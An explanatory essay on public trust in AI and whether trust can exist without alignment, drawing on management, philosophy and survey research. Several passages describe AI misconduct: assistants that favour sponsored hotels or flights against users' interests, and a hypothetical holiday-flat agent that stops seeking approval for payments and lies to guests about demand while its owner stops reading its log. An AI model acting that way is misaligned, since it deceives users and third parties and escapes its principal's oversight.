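# Public Trust in AI and Whether It Can Be Separated from Alignment

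## What trust, trustworthiness and alignment mean

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to make themselves vulnerable to the actions of AI systems and the organisations behind them. People show this trust when they follow a chatbot's advice about a rash, or let an assistant spend a holiday budget on their credit card. Psychologists, management scholars, philosophers and computer scientists all study it. Governments have also made it a policy aim. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that trust was among the principles behind the voluntary commitments the US government secured from leading AI companies.

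Alignment is the fit between what a system actually pursues and the values and interests of some named party, such as the user. People may trust a system that works against them, or refuse one that would have served them well, so neither trust nor alignment guarantees the other. How far the two can be separated, and whether a company could gain trust without building an aligned system, depends on distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur.

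### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance, alignment

Much of the research on trust in AI borrows its definition from management science. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Trust is also specific to the action expected, so a manager may trust an analyst to prepare figures but not to phone an important client. Because willingness comes before any act, someone can trust a translation tool and still pay a human to translate a contract, where the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

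Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust for a given task, whether or not anyone gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* likewise treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. It also draws a distinction that is important for AI, between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which is given to a party that is in fact trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, as when a skilled swindler gives victims good evidence that he is trustworthy.

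Reliance asks for less. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, with no belief about its motives or commitments. The philosopher Annette Baier separated the two by how people react to failure: a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, whereas a friend who fails to turn up may have betrayed someone. Predictability is therefore a poor stand-in for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict this boss perfectly, and for that very reason they keep bad news to themselves. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be an object of trust at all, or only of reliance.)

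*Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (Barnett, 2024) starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's well-known definition, which says a system is aligned with an operator when it "is trying to do what" the operator wants. Barnett objects that this covers two different situations. The system may do what the operator wants as part of a bargain, as a hired worker does for a wage, or because it has the same values and wants the same outcome for its own sake. Its behaviour can look identical in both cases for as long as the bargain holds.

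Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and alignment can each occur without the others. People trust a swindler who doesn't deserve it, while a sound diagnostic tool may be trustworthy even though no doctor will use it. Employees who plan around their boss's temper rely on it without trusting the boss. An assistant might be aligned, in that it pursues exactly what its user wants, but too inept to be trustworthy. A system can also be trustworthy without being aligned, at least for a narrow task. The maker of a free calculator app may care only about selling advertisements, but users can still be right to trust its sums.

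### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues, three management scholars, also offered an explanation of why one person trusts another. Earlier authors had named between one and ten characteristics of the trusted party, and Mayer and colleagues reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the trusted party adheres to principles the person trusting finds acceptable. Someone who consistently puts profit above everything else will therefore still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

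Ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently, which the paper illustrates with an employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague who knows the company well is able to help, but might not be willing to. Even if the colleague is also known to be honourable, the employee may hesitate to confess a mistake, since an upright manager with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information for the company's benefit. A mentor with plenty of goodwill but little skill could be worse than none, because bad advice can damage a career. A perceived lack of any one factor can therefore undermine trust, although the paper treats all three as matters of degree and leaves open how low each can fall.

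In the model, people also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Integrity should matter most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up only through repeated dealings. These are propositions for others to test.

Every input to the model is a perception, which is what matters most for the relation between trust and alignment. Trust depends on how able, benevolent and principled the other party seems, whether or not the impression is accurate. Faked goodwill should therefore produce as much trust as real goodwill for as long as people believe it.

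The model describes trust between two people in an organisation, and it is somewhat hard to apply to software. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) observes that ability corresponds fairly well to functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity are awkward to attribute to something that is not an agent. One way around this is to consider the people who made the software as well.

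### Two targets and two grounds

Manzini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, analyse trust in AI assistants, meaning systems that plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf through ordinary language. They distinguish trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, and divide each into two kinds. Competence trust is the expectation that the assistant or developer can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the expectation that it serves the user's values and interests.

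Trust in an AI assistant involves four expectations, and each can be wrong by itself. An assistant deserves trust if it is capable of doing its job and is aligned with the user. This requires a developer who is competent enough to build such a system and has the motives and commitments to make it aligned. Advertising can lead users to overestimate an assistant's competence, and a user who hands over the household finances may know too little to notice bad advice. Users may also believe an assistant is aligned because of the role it plays. Someone who consults an AI medical assistant may expect the commitment to a patient's welfare that professional duties impose on doctors, even though no such duties apply to the software.

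A footnote in the paper links its second ground to the older model: alignment, as the paper uses the word, includes both benevolence and integrity. This usefully connects a large body of research on trust between people to the technical field that tries to make AI systems pursue the right goals. It also has two drawbacks. The first is that it blurs the distinction between benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who is generous to one favoured employee and unscrupulous with everyone else, and they ask whether the employee can help wondering when the betrayal will come. An assistant or a company could combine benevolence with a lack of integrity in the same way, and a single score for "alignment" would hide it.

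The second problem is more serious, because benevolence and integrity in the 1995 model are perceptions, whereas alignment is a fact about what a system pursues. Strictly, the two older factors correspond to perceived alignment, which is how far a person believes that a system shares or serves their values. Researchers can measure this belief, but a high score doesn't show that the belief is correct.

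### How people judge what they cannot see

Mayer's model starts once people have already formed a perception of trustworthiness. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain how that perception forms. The model adapts psychological work on how people judge one another's personalities. People can't see extraversion directly, so they infer it from signs such as colourful clothes and a lot of talking. Similarly, people arrive at an AI system's perceived trustworthiness through trust cues, because they can't see its actual trustworthiness. These cues are observable features such as a polished interface, a company logo, a published accuracy figure or a colleague's remark.

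How close the perception comes to the truth depends on four things:

- **Relevance.** A cue is relevant if it tracks actual trustworthiness. Measured performance on the task does so, and the popularity of the brand does so much less. Human-likeness may not do so at all, since a developer can give a human manner to any system, however poor, and yet it often has a strong effect on people's judgement.
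- **Availability.** The quality of the training data would tell a user a good deal, but users seldom have access to it.
- **Detection.** A developer may publish the relevant information behind a faint link that nobody clicks.
- **Utilisation.** People must also give a cue the right weight. Lay users seem to let a few experiences of their own outweigh the results of large-scale testing, and errors at the start of an acquaintance count for more than later ones.

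The first two are on the system's side, so in practice the developer has a large say in them, and the design of the interface affects the third. People therefore judge an AI system partly on evidence that an interested party has selected. The evidence also passes through several people. A designer tests the system and writes a manual, a certifier reads the manual and issues a label, an employer sees the label and buys the system, and an employee hears the chief executive praise the purchase. Schlicker and colleagues describe each of these as a second-hand cue, shaped by the standards of whoever produced it. Some cues are honest mistakes and others are fraudulent, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

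On this model, even actual trustworthiness is relative to the person and their standards. A system that is right 85% of the time might be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but useless to an expert. Trustworthiness can also differ between people with the same standard. Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both require a skin-cancer detector to be right in 90% of cases. If it is right in 95% of cases on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the first person. A "trustworthy AI" label conceals this, since readers may assume that the certifier's standards match their own.

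Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's actual trustworthiness on each task. Haritz and colleagues describe two failures of calibration: overtrust, where people place confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and undertrust, where they reject one that is safe and reliable. Schlicker and colleagues are wary of the term, finding that researchers have used it to mean a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, a match between trust and some technical property such as accuracy, and the correct acceptance or rejection of individual outputs. They also warn against blaming users too quickly. A person may weigh every available cue sensibly and still be wrong because the cue that mattered was missing. That judgement is justified but inaccurate, and the remedy is to give users the evidence they lacked.

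The model is theoretical, and the paper proposing it says that every concept in it still needs empirical testing, but it exposes a weakness in much of the existing evidence. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that the field tends to confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some studies measure the user's state, through rating scales or counts of how often people follow a system's advice, while others compute technical metrics that describe the system. The review found no explicit verification or validation in 34 of the papers. A report that some feature makes an AI system "more trustworthy" may therefore mean only that people felt better about the system.

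### Aligned with whom?

Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of an AI assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit the user's preferences, values and interests. In fact, the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for the advantage. The assistant is competent and does exactly what its developer intended, but it fails the user. A medical assistant trained by its developer on a forum where amateurs swap remedies would have a different fault, because it would have drifted from what its developer intended.

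Calling an AI system "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom, because a system can be aligned with its developer but not with its users or society. For this reason, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, the user, the developer and society, and lists ways in which a system can favour one of them at another's expense. For example, it may manipulate users to further the developer's goals, or help its user dominate other people.

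Writing about AI assistants has discussed the conflict between developers and users for some years. *AI loyalty* (2020) pointed out that many AI systems contain conflicts of interest that subtly benefit their creators or funders, and that these systems had no obligation to act in users' best interests, unlike doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, who are legally obliged to. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adds that the conflict extends over time. A developer can revise an assistant's persona, memory and engagement settings at will, and users cannot check whose interests the changes serve. An assistant that serves its user today may therefore not do so after the next update. As in Barnett's bargain, developers have a commercial reason to please users, but also other commercial reasons that sometimes conflict with it.

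The booking assistant was hypothetical in 2024 but is much less so now. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers, acting as the operator, gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much. Most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* itself tested four short instructions that a user could add. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The models could evidently find the better flight without the instruction, which changed whether they followed the operator's wishes or the user's. A user who didn't add it would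 have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Trusted or not, aligned or not

A user may or may not trust an AI, and the AI may or may not be aligned with that user, which gives four combinations. Haritz and colleagues draw a similar grid for trust and trustworthiness, following earlier work by Lee and See on trust in automation.

| | The system is aligned with the user | The system is not aligned with the user |
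|---|---|---|
| **The user trusts it** | A commuter follows a navigation app that looks for the quickest way home, and finds it. | A traveller lets an assistant choose a hotel, and it favours hotels that have paid for access. |
| **The user does not trust it** | A pensioner refuses to use an assistant that would have found a benefit she is entitled to. | A shopper ignores a retailer's chatbot that pushes an overpriced warranty. |

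The traveller loses money and may never find out. The pensioner's loss is just as invisible, and Manzini and colleagues worry that some groups will suffer such losses more than others. Distrust may be concentrated among older people, or in communities that earlier technologies left worse off, so that refusing to use AI widens existing gaps.

In the grid's other two cells, trust and alignment agree. But agreement in a single case is weak evidence of good judgement, because a commuter who trusts every navigation app will be right about the honest ones. The commuter's trust is calibrated only if it would have dropped had the app begun sending drivers past the shops of paying sponsors. The grid also leaves out competence and reduces matters of degree to yes or no, although an assistant may serve its user well on recipes and badly on hotels.

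The cell with the traveller in it is the contested one. A developer might produce such a case by accident, or deliberately through engineered trust, which is trust that design or communication raises without changing how well the system deserves it. The question of whether trust can be separated from alignment in this way has four parts, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

1. Can trust and alignment differ in concept? The definitions above suggest so, since one is an attitude of a person and the other a fact about a system, but anyone who denies that machines are proper objects of trust will want to put the question differently.
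2. Can anyone produce trust without alignment in practice? This is a question for experiments and for the record of products already on the market.
3. Does such trust last, or do users, journalists and regulators sooner or later find out?
4. Is it permissible to produce it, even where it works and nobody complains?

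## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers think that nobody can trust an AI system, however well it works. In their view, only beings that have motives and can make commitments can be trusted, so someone who claims to trust a chatbot is merely relying on it. If they are right, the question of whether trust can exist without alignment needs rewording before anyone can answer it.

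In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and the EU's AI legislation built on them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

### The argument against trusting machines

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, defend the phrase against Metzinger, but first they set out the sceptical argument:

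1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person trusting it, or keeps to moral obligations towards them.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion means that the words "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" don't apply to AI systems, much as colours don't apply to numbers. An AI system is therefore not untrustworthy in the way a swindler is.

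The first premise goes back to Baier's contrast between a friend, who can betray us, and a clock, which can only disappoint us. We can also merely rely on a person. If a lecturer uses a colleague's daily walk past the door at five to twelve as a signal to leave for class, and the colleague stays at home one day, the lecturer may be late but has no grounds for complaint. The lecturer would have grounds if the colleague had promised to knock and forgot. Baier thought that trust adds an expectation of goodwill to reliance. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis point out in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that such a commitment can be implicit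 or come with a role. A bookshelf has no commitments, so its owner can only rely on it.

Baier's contrast has become sharper as others have retold it. According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, her words were that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". It is easier to imagine a navigation app letting someone down than betraying them, though even being let down seems to require that somebody owed something.

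Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that choosing a less demanding account of trust doesn't help those who think AI can be trusted. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, explains the reasoning. Affective accounts require the trusted party to care, and normative accounts require it to be answerable for what it ought to do, so applying either to AI systems would mean attributing to them human traits that they lack. The rational-choice account requires only an estimate of how likely the other party is to perform. An AI system can meet that standard, but so can a bus, and the account can't explain why people feel betrayed and not just unlucky when they are let down. Ryan recommended talking about "reliable AI" instead.

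The second premise has had less scrutiny. Zanotti and colleagues assume it because machines with intentions and free will were still a conjecture when they wrote. Some philosophers have tried to deny it by defining agency more loosely. Durán and Pozzi describe a proposal by Starke and colleagues, who compare AI to the Berlin key, a door key that users cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. In their view, the key has minimal agency because it helps get people to lock up, and AI could have this agency too. But the kind of agency a key can have is a poor basis for holding anything to a commitment.

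The sceptics' own arguments give a better reason to doubt that AI can only be relied on. The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*), which leaves room for a machine that is an agent. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues against trusting AI because narrow AI systems, unlike animals and institutions, can't respond to being trusted. That reason holds only as long as the systems stay narrow. An assistant that takes more care when its user writes "I'm counting on you for this" responds to trust in at least a thin sense. Whether a thin sense is enough is unsettled, but the claim that AI can't respond to trust could be true of one system and false of another.

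Ordinary speakers don't share the sceptics' doubts about talk of trusting AI. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite an experiment whose participants thought it made sense to talk of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five. This doesn't refute Ryan, since the participants may have been making the mistake he describes. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, who are also sceptics, argue that companies design voice assistants to sound like people and encourage intimacy, which leads users to treat them as someone who can deserve praise or blame. Even so, the finding gives psychologists something to measure, because users can be willing to make themselves vulnerable to an AI whether or not it is a fit object of trust.

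### Trust as not asking questions

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen rejects the first premise, arguing that besides the trust philosophers usually discuss, there is a form that has nothing to do with the other party's motives. Trusting something to do a job, in this sense, means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. People with this attitude are disposed both to accept immediately that the thing will work and to brush aside doubts about accepting it, though strong enough doubts can still get through. People need it because they don't have enough attention to keep rechecking everything they depend on.

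Nguyen's main example is a climber's rope. A beginner halfway up a wall may depend on the rope completely but be unable to stop worrying about it, which is reliance without trust. In one training method, beginners repeatedly jump off a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them. They stop questioning whether the rope will hold, even though the rope is the same and a well-read beginner already knew that modern ropes don't break in normal use.

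A second example is more telling because it involves people. Another driver once swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought just as well of their intentions, but could no longer drive without suspicion. That suspicion was a loss of trust, so trust must consist of more than beliefs about other people's goodwill.

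Nguyen also accepts Baier's test and argues that objects can pass it. People say that their memory betrayed them, or that the ground did in an earthquake, although neither had promised anything. Nguyen thinks they feel betrayed when something they have made part of their own thinking and acting stops working as part of it. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but a car whose steering fails provokes a much sharper reaction. Sceptics may call this talk of betrayal a metaphor. Nguyen disagrees, but adds that even if it were one, people would have a reason for choosing that metaphor, and the attitude behind it would still need explaining.

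Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also argues that people really do trust inanimate objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic form of trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before any justified belief.

Ferrario and colleagues propose, in a view close to Nguyen's, that trust begins when a person stops monitoring a system. Durán and Pozzi object that mere reliance doesn't need monitoring either, since most people rely on a lamp without checking it. Nguyen's view partly answers this, because it requires trust to resist some reasons for doubt. Walkers who haven't thought about the path, but would start watching their feet at the first bump, are therefore in a neutral state. This preserves the distinction between trust and reliance but makes it a matter of degree. Readers who thought the difference was a moral one will feel that Nguyen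 is describing a different distinction.

### Trust in the makers

Another reply accepts the sceptics' first premise and looks for a trustee who satisfies it. The philosopher Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. They have motives and can make promises, and a court can hold them responsible. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis mention an American couple who sued Google after they were attacked and robbed while following Google Maps directions through a dangerous neighbourhood.

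Philip Nickel's account gives the AI system a larger role in the trust relationship. A doctor who lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care gives it some discretion and expects it to work as it should. The developers are obliged to make it do so, and the doctor trusts them "through" the application. Durán and Pozzi find it unclear whom or what the doctor trusts on this account, and suspect that it is the developers after all.

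Both versions appeal to people who worry that talk of trustworthy machines lets companies escape responsibility. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has warned that companies will try to evade liability by pointing to their software's autonomy. But restricting trust to people also limits our ability to distrust AI, a drawback that Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, thinks the debate has overlooked. A user who suspects a chatbot of working against them could not, strictly speaking, call it untrustworthy.

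Trusting the makers instead raises two further difficulties. First, makers can't always foresee what an adaptive system will do, as Durán and Pozzi note, so a failure that feels like a breach of trust to the user may not reflect anything the makers intended or neglected. Second, the makers are mostly companies, and Hawley herself was sceptical about trusting groups, mainly because she thought that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, argues that it can apply, provided that people assess the group's commitments. A sceptic who uses Hawley's account of commitment to show that nobody can trust ChatGPT therefore needs something like Bennett's argument to say that people can trust OpenAI.

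Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, accept that trust in the strict sense may hold only between humans, and extend the word to AI by analogy. They attribute trustworthiness to a whole network in which people still play a fundamental part, rather than to the machine or its makers alone. This seems sensible as a guide for regulators, who have to inspect the company as well as the code, but it is less help to a user deciding whether to follow a particular piece of advice.

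### Trustworthiness without motives

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, keep the idea of obligation but drop the motives. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its function. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, summarises this as saying that a system is trustworthy for a task if it is obliged to complete the task and has a strong enough disposition to do so. The obligation can come from its design function, which is what its makers built it to do, or from its etiological function, which is roughly the past success that explains why things of that kind still exist. A heart ought to pump blood in this second sense, even though it has no motives.

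The account runs into trouble when makers and users want different things. The travel assistant that favours hotels that pay fulfils its design function whenever it steers a booking to one of them. Its etiological function may be different, because travellers keep using it in the belief that it finds them good hotels. Simion and Kelp could answer that trustworthiness is always relative to a task, so the assistant is trustworthy for steering bookings and untrustworthy for finding the best room. But it is untrustworthy for finding the best room only if that is one of its functions, which the company can dispute.

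Zanotti and colleagues ask what purpose the notion of trustworthy AI serves, and look for the answer in the European guidelines. Of the guidelines' seven requirements, only one, technical robustness and safety, covers performance such as accuracy. The others include privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight. Zanotti and colleagues keep the term "trustworthy AI" because "reliable AI" would leave these out. On their account, trust in humans and trust in AI are separate notions with a common core. Both involve vulnerability in the face of risk, and both require more than reliability. Trust in a person also depends on motives or moral obligation, while trust in an AI system also depends on fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy.

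A sceptic could accept every item on that list and still question calling it trustworthiness. Zanotti and colleagues allow that reading the word as a metaphor would also answer Metzinger's charge, so this part of the dispute is largely about naming. But their definition has a substantive consequence. If it includes respect for autonomy, a system that manipulates its users is untrustworthy, however accurate it is. The definition then makes part of alignment a condition of trustworthiness, though not of trust.

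### A rope and an agent

On all of these accounts, the climber should find out whether the rope is sound. For Ryan, the climber merely relies on the rope, but for Nguyen, an experienced climber trusts it. Simion and Kelp's account fits the case well, since a rope has a clear function and a sound one reliably fulfils it. Trust in the makers fits worst because, as Nguyen observes, a climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares about what has happened to it since it was made, not about the manufacturer's good intentions.

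An agent that works unsupervised for weeks is a harder case. Suppose the owner of a holiday flat asks an AI agent to run it for two months, answering enquiries, setting prices and paying the cleaner. In the first week, the agent asks before every payment. By the fifth week it has stopped asking, because the owner always said yes. It has also found that guests book faster if it tells them somebody else is about to take the dates, which is usually untrue. The flat is fully booked, and the owner no longer reads the agent's log.

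Ryan would say that the owner relied on the agent and made a prediction that turned out wrong. But the owner never predicted any particular action, and used an agent to avoid having to. The owner expected the agent to keep within acceptable limits, whatever methods it found. This is close to what Hawley meant by counting on a commitment, and "reliance", a word that suits clocks and shelves, describes it badly. The agent may still not have made a commitment. If nothing in the agent corresponds to what the owner expects of it, the owner's trust is real but misplaced.

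The other accounts each explain part of the case. The company behind the agent decided how much freedom the agent had to change its methods, so on Nickel's account we can still hold the company responsible, even though it did not choose to mislead guests and may not have foreseen that the agent would. On Simion and Kelp's account, whether the agent is trustworthy depends on whether its function is just to fill the flat or to fill it honestly.

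Nguyen describes the owner's state of mind best, and also identifies its danger. The more complex a trusted tool is, the more ways it can change unseen. When Google alters its search engine, for example, it alters part of how its users think. An agent can also change its own methods. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper that accepts Nguyen's form of trust in AI, recommends combining it with vigilance, a readiness to suspend trust when signs of malfunction appear, without searching for them. A climber who notices a frayed patch in a rope can follow that advice, but the owner of the flat sees no sign of malfunction, because only bookings and income are visible and both look excellent.

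### What follows for trust without alignment

None of these accounts, even the most demanding, makes alignment a condition of trust. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and whose patients very probably trusted her. Alemi was a human being with motives and took on a doctor's commitments, so she met every requirement that sceptics set for what can be trusted. Even if the sceptics' argument is sound, it therefore doesn't restore the link between being trusted and deserving trust. Replacing "trust" with "reliance" wouldn't remove the practical problem either, because a company could still lead people to rely on a system that works against them.

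The argument does change whose alignment matters. Manzini and colleagues treated trust in the developer as one of two kinds, but for a sceptic it is the only kind. The question is then whether the developer's interests fit the user's, and the current assistant's good behaviour is only indirect evidence of that. A company might offer a scrupulously helpful assistant while it builds a following, intending to sell recommendations later. Its users would already be trusting a party whose interests conflict with theirs, even though the assistant had so far served them perfectly.

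If trust is an unquestioning attitude, it can exist without alignment, since people can trust a rope, which has no aims to align with theirs. A company can gain this kind of trust without persuading anyone that its product is benevolent or making any claim about the product's values. It only has to give users no reason to question the product, and fast, smooth service with the log hidden might be enough.

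## How far adoption depends on trust

People use many things they don't much trust, such as budget airlines and social media, so a company may be able to attract users to an AI system without earning their trust. Surveys give this some support, since in many countries more people use AI than say they are willing to trust it. If trust didn't affect what people do, companies would have little reason to engineer it. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as adoption.

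### Use, acceptance and submission

A teacher who has a chatbot draft letters to parents is making personal use of AI. The same teacher may disapprove of police forces using AI to recognise faces. That opinion concerns acceptance, which is approval of a system's use in society and doesn't require any contact with it. If the teacher applies for a mortgage at a bank whose software scores applicants, the teacher submits to the software only to get a loan, which is neither personal use nor acceptance. Job applicants and people claiming welfare benefits can be in the same position.

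Distrust has a different effect in each case. The teacher can stop using the chatbot at once, and can vote for a party that promises to restrict face recognition. Distrust of the bank's software achieves very little, because the bank chose to adopt it and could score just as many applicants with it even if they all distrusted it.

Surveys often merge these outcomes by asking how people feel about "AI". *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes a related difficulty. Gallup is measuring attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, and expects large groups of people to have heard of AI but never used it. Their answers about whether they trust AI can't be based on their own experience of using it.

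Even personal use is hard to measure. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research to the public, cites a survey backed by the Federal Reserve which found that 55% of American adults used AI tools. It also cites Microsoft figures of around 35% for the UK and under 30% for Denmark.

### A survey of 47 countries

The fullest evidence comes from a University of Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Just over 1,000 adults in each country answered online in their own language, and the samples generally matched the national population on age, gender and region. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded the study, but the university team ran it independently.

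*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of respondents intentionally used AI on a regular basis, while 46% were willing to trust it. Regular use included use once every few months. The paper's examples of trust are relying on a system's output and sharing information with it. Both make a person vulnerable, so the measure is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust between people.

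At least 20% of respondents use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. This minimum is the difference between the two figures, and it assumes that everyone willing to trust AI also uses it regularly. If some of them don't, the share is higher.

Acceptance was more common than either, at 72%, although for most people it was only low or moderate. In all 47 countries, respondents also thought better of AI's technical ability than of its safety, security and effects on society. In Manzini and colleagues' terms, people seem to have more competence trust than alignment trust. The survey's categories don't match these terms exactly, because an AI system can be insecure without working against anyone's interests.

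In emerging economies, 80% of respondents used AI regularly, 57% trusted it and 84% accepted it, compared with 58%, 39% and 65% in advanced economies. This suggests that trust and adoption go together, though part of the pattern may come from who answered the survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, points out that online surveys can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, as this one did with urban and educated people in Nigeria. It also reports the opposite pattern in data on whole populations, where adoption rises with national income. The differences held after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, but those controls don't correct for living in a city or having a good internet connection.

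### What goes with trust and acceptance

Gillespie and colleagues built a structural equation model, a set of equations that a computer fits all at once, to find out which beliefs matter most. In this method, researchers combine the answers to related questions into scores, such as one for trust and one for perceived risk. They draw arrows between the scores to show what they think influences what, and the computer estimates how strong each arrow would have to be to reproduce the pattern in the answers. Each estimated strength describes the link that remains after accounting for the other factors in the model.

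Trust predicts acceptance of AI with a coefficient of 0.43. This usually means that if two people are alike on everything else in the model but one is a standard deviation higher on trust, that person's acceptance will tend to be 0.43 of a standard deviation higher. The strongest of the four predictors of trust, by far, is an institutional score, which combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with confidence in governments, companies, universities and health organisations to use AI in the public's interest. The other three are the benefits people expect from AI, their concern about its risks, and their AI literacy, which covers how well they think they understand and can use AI and whether they have had training.

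| Predictor | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional safeguards and confidence | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The last column is the sum of the direct link and the link through trust, which is the link to trust multiplied by 0.43. About three-fifths of the total for institutions runs through trust, compared with less than a third for expected benefits. People who expect to gain from AI therefore tend to approve of it, largely regardless of whether they trust it.

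The link between perceived risk and trust in AI is surprisingly weak. Very worried people trusted AI only slightly less than calmer people with the same confidence in institutions and expectations of benefit. Gillespie and colleagues think this helps explain why people accept AI and use it for their own advantage despite their concerns.

On average, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance measures were in place, such as monitoring of its reliability, human oversight or adherence to international standards. This fits the strong institutional link, but the finding is weaker than it sounds because the question was hypothetical and respondents could endorse a safeguard without giving anything up. People who want human oversight may never check whether a system has it, and a reassuring claim about oversight might affect them as much as actual oversight.

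### What the model cannot show

The model's final outcome is acceptance, and it does not extend to use. For use, the study reports simple correlations. Employees who trusted AI more for work also used it more often. The correlation was 0.46, so trust and frequency of use share about a fifth of their variation. That is a substantial link for a survey, but it leaves most of the variation in use unexplained.

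The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, an unusually high figure for research on attitudes, but some of this may come from measuring the same attitude more than once. Its trust score combines willingness to trust AI with the perception that AI is trustworthy, and its institutional score includes confidence that organisations will use AI in the public's best interests. Someone who thinks well of AI in general will score high on both. Philosophers who hold that trust in AI is really trust in its makers would not be surprised by the 0.62, since on their view the two scores partly measure the same thing.

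A bigger limitation is that respondents answered only once, about themselves. The directions of the arrows in the model are assumptions, and a model with some of them reversed could fit the same answers equally well. Trust might lead people to use AI, using AI might lead them to trust it, or a third factor, plausibly income, could produce both. Respondents with high incomes were twice as likely to trust AI as those with low incomes, and also much more likely to use it and to have had AI training.

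NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their private lives had some or a lot of trust, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of those who never used it. NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other. This may well be true, but the results of a single survey would look the same if the influence ran in only one direction.

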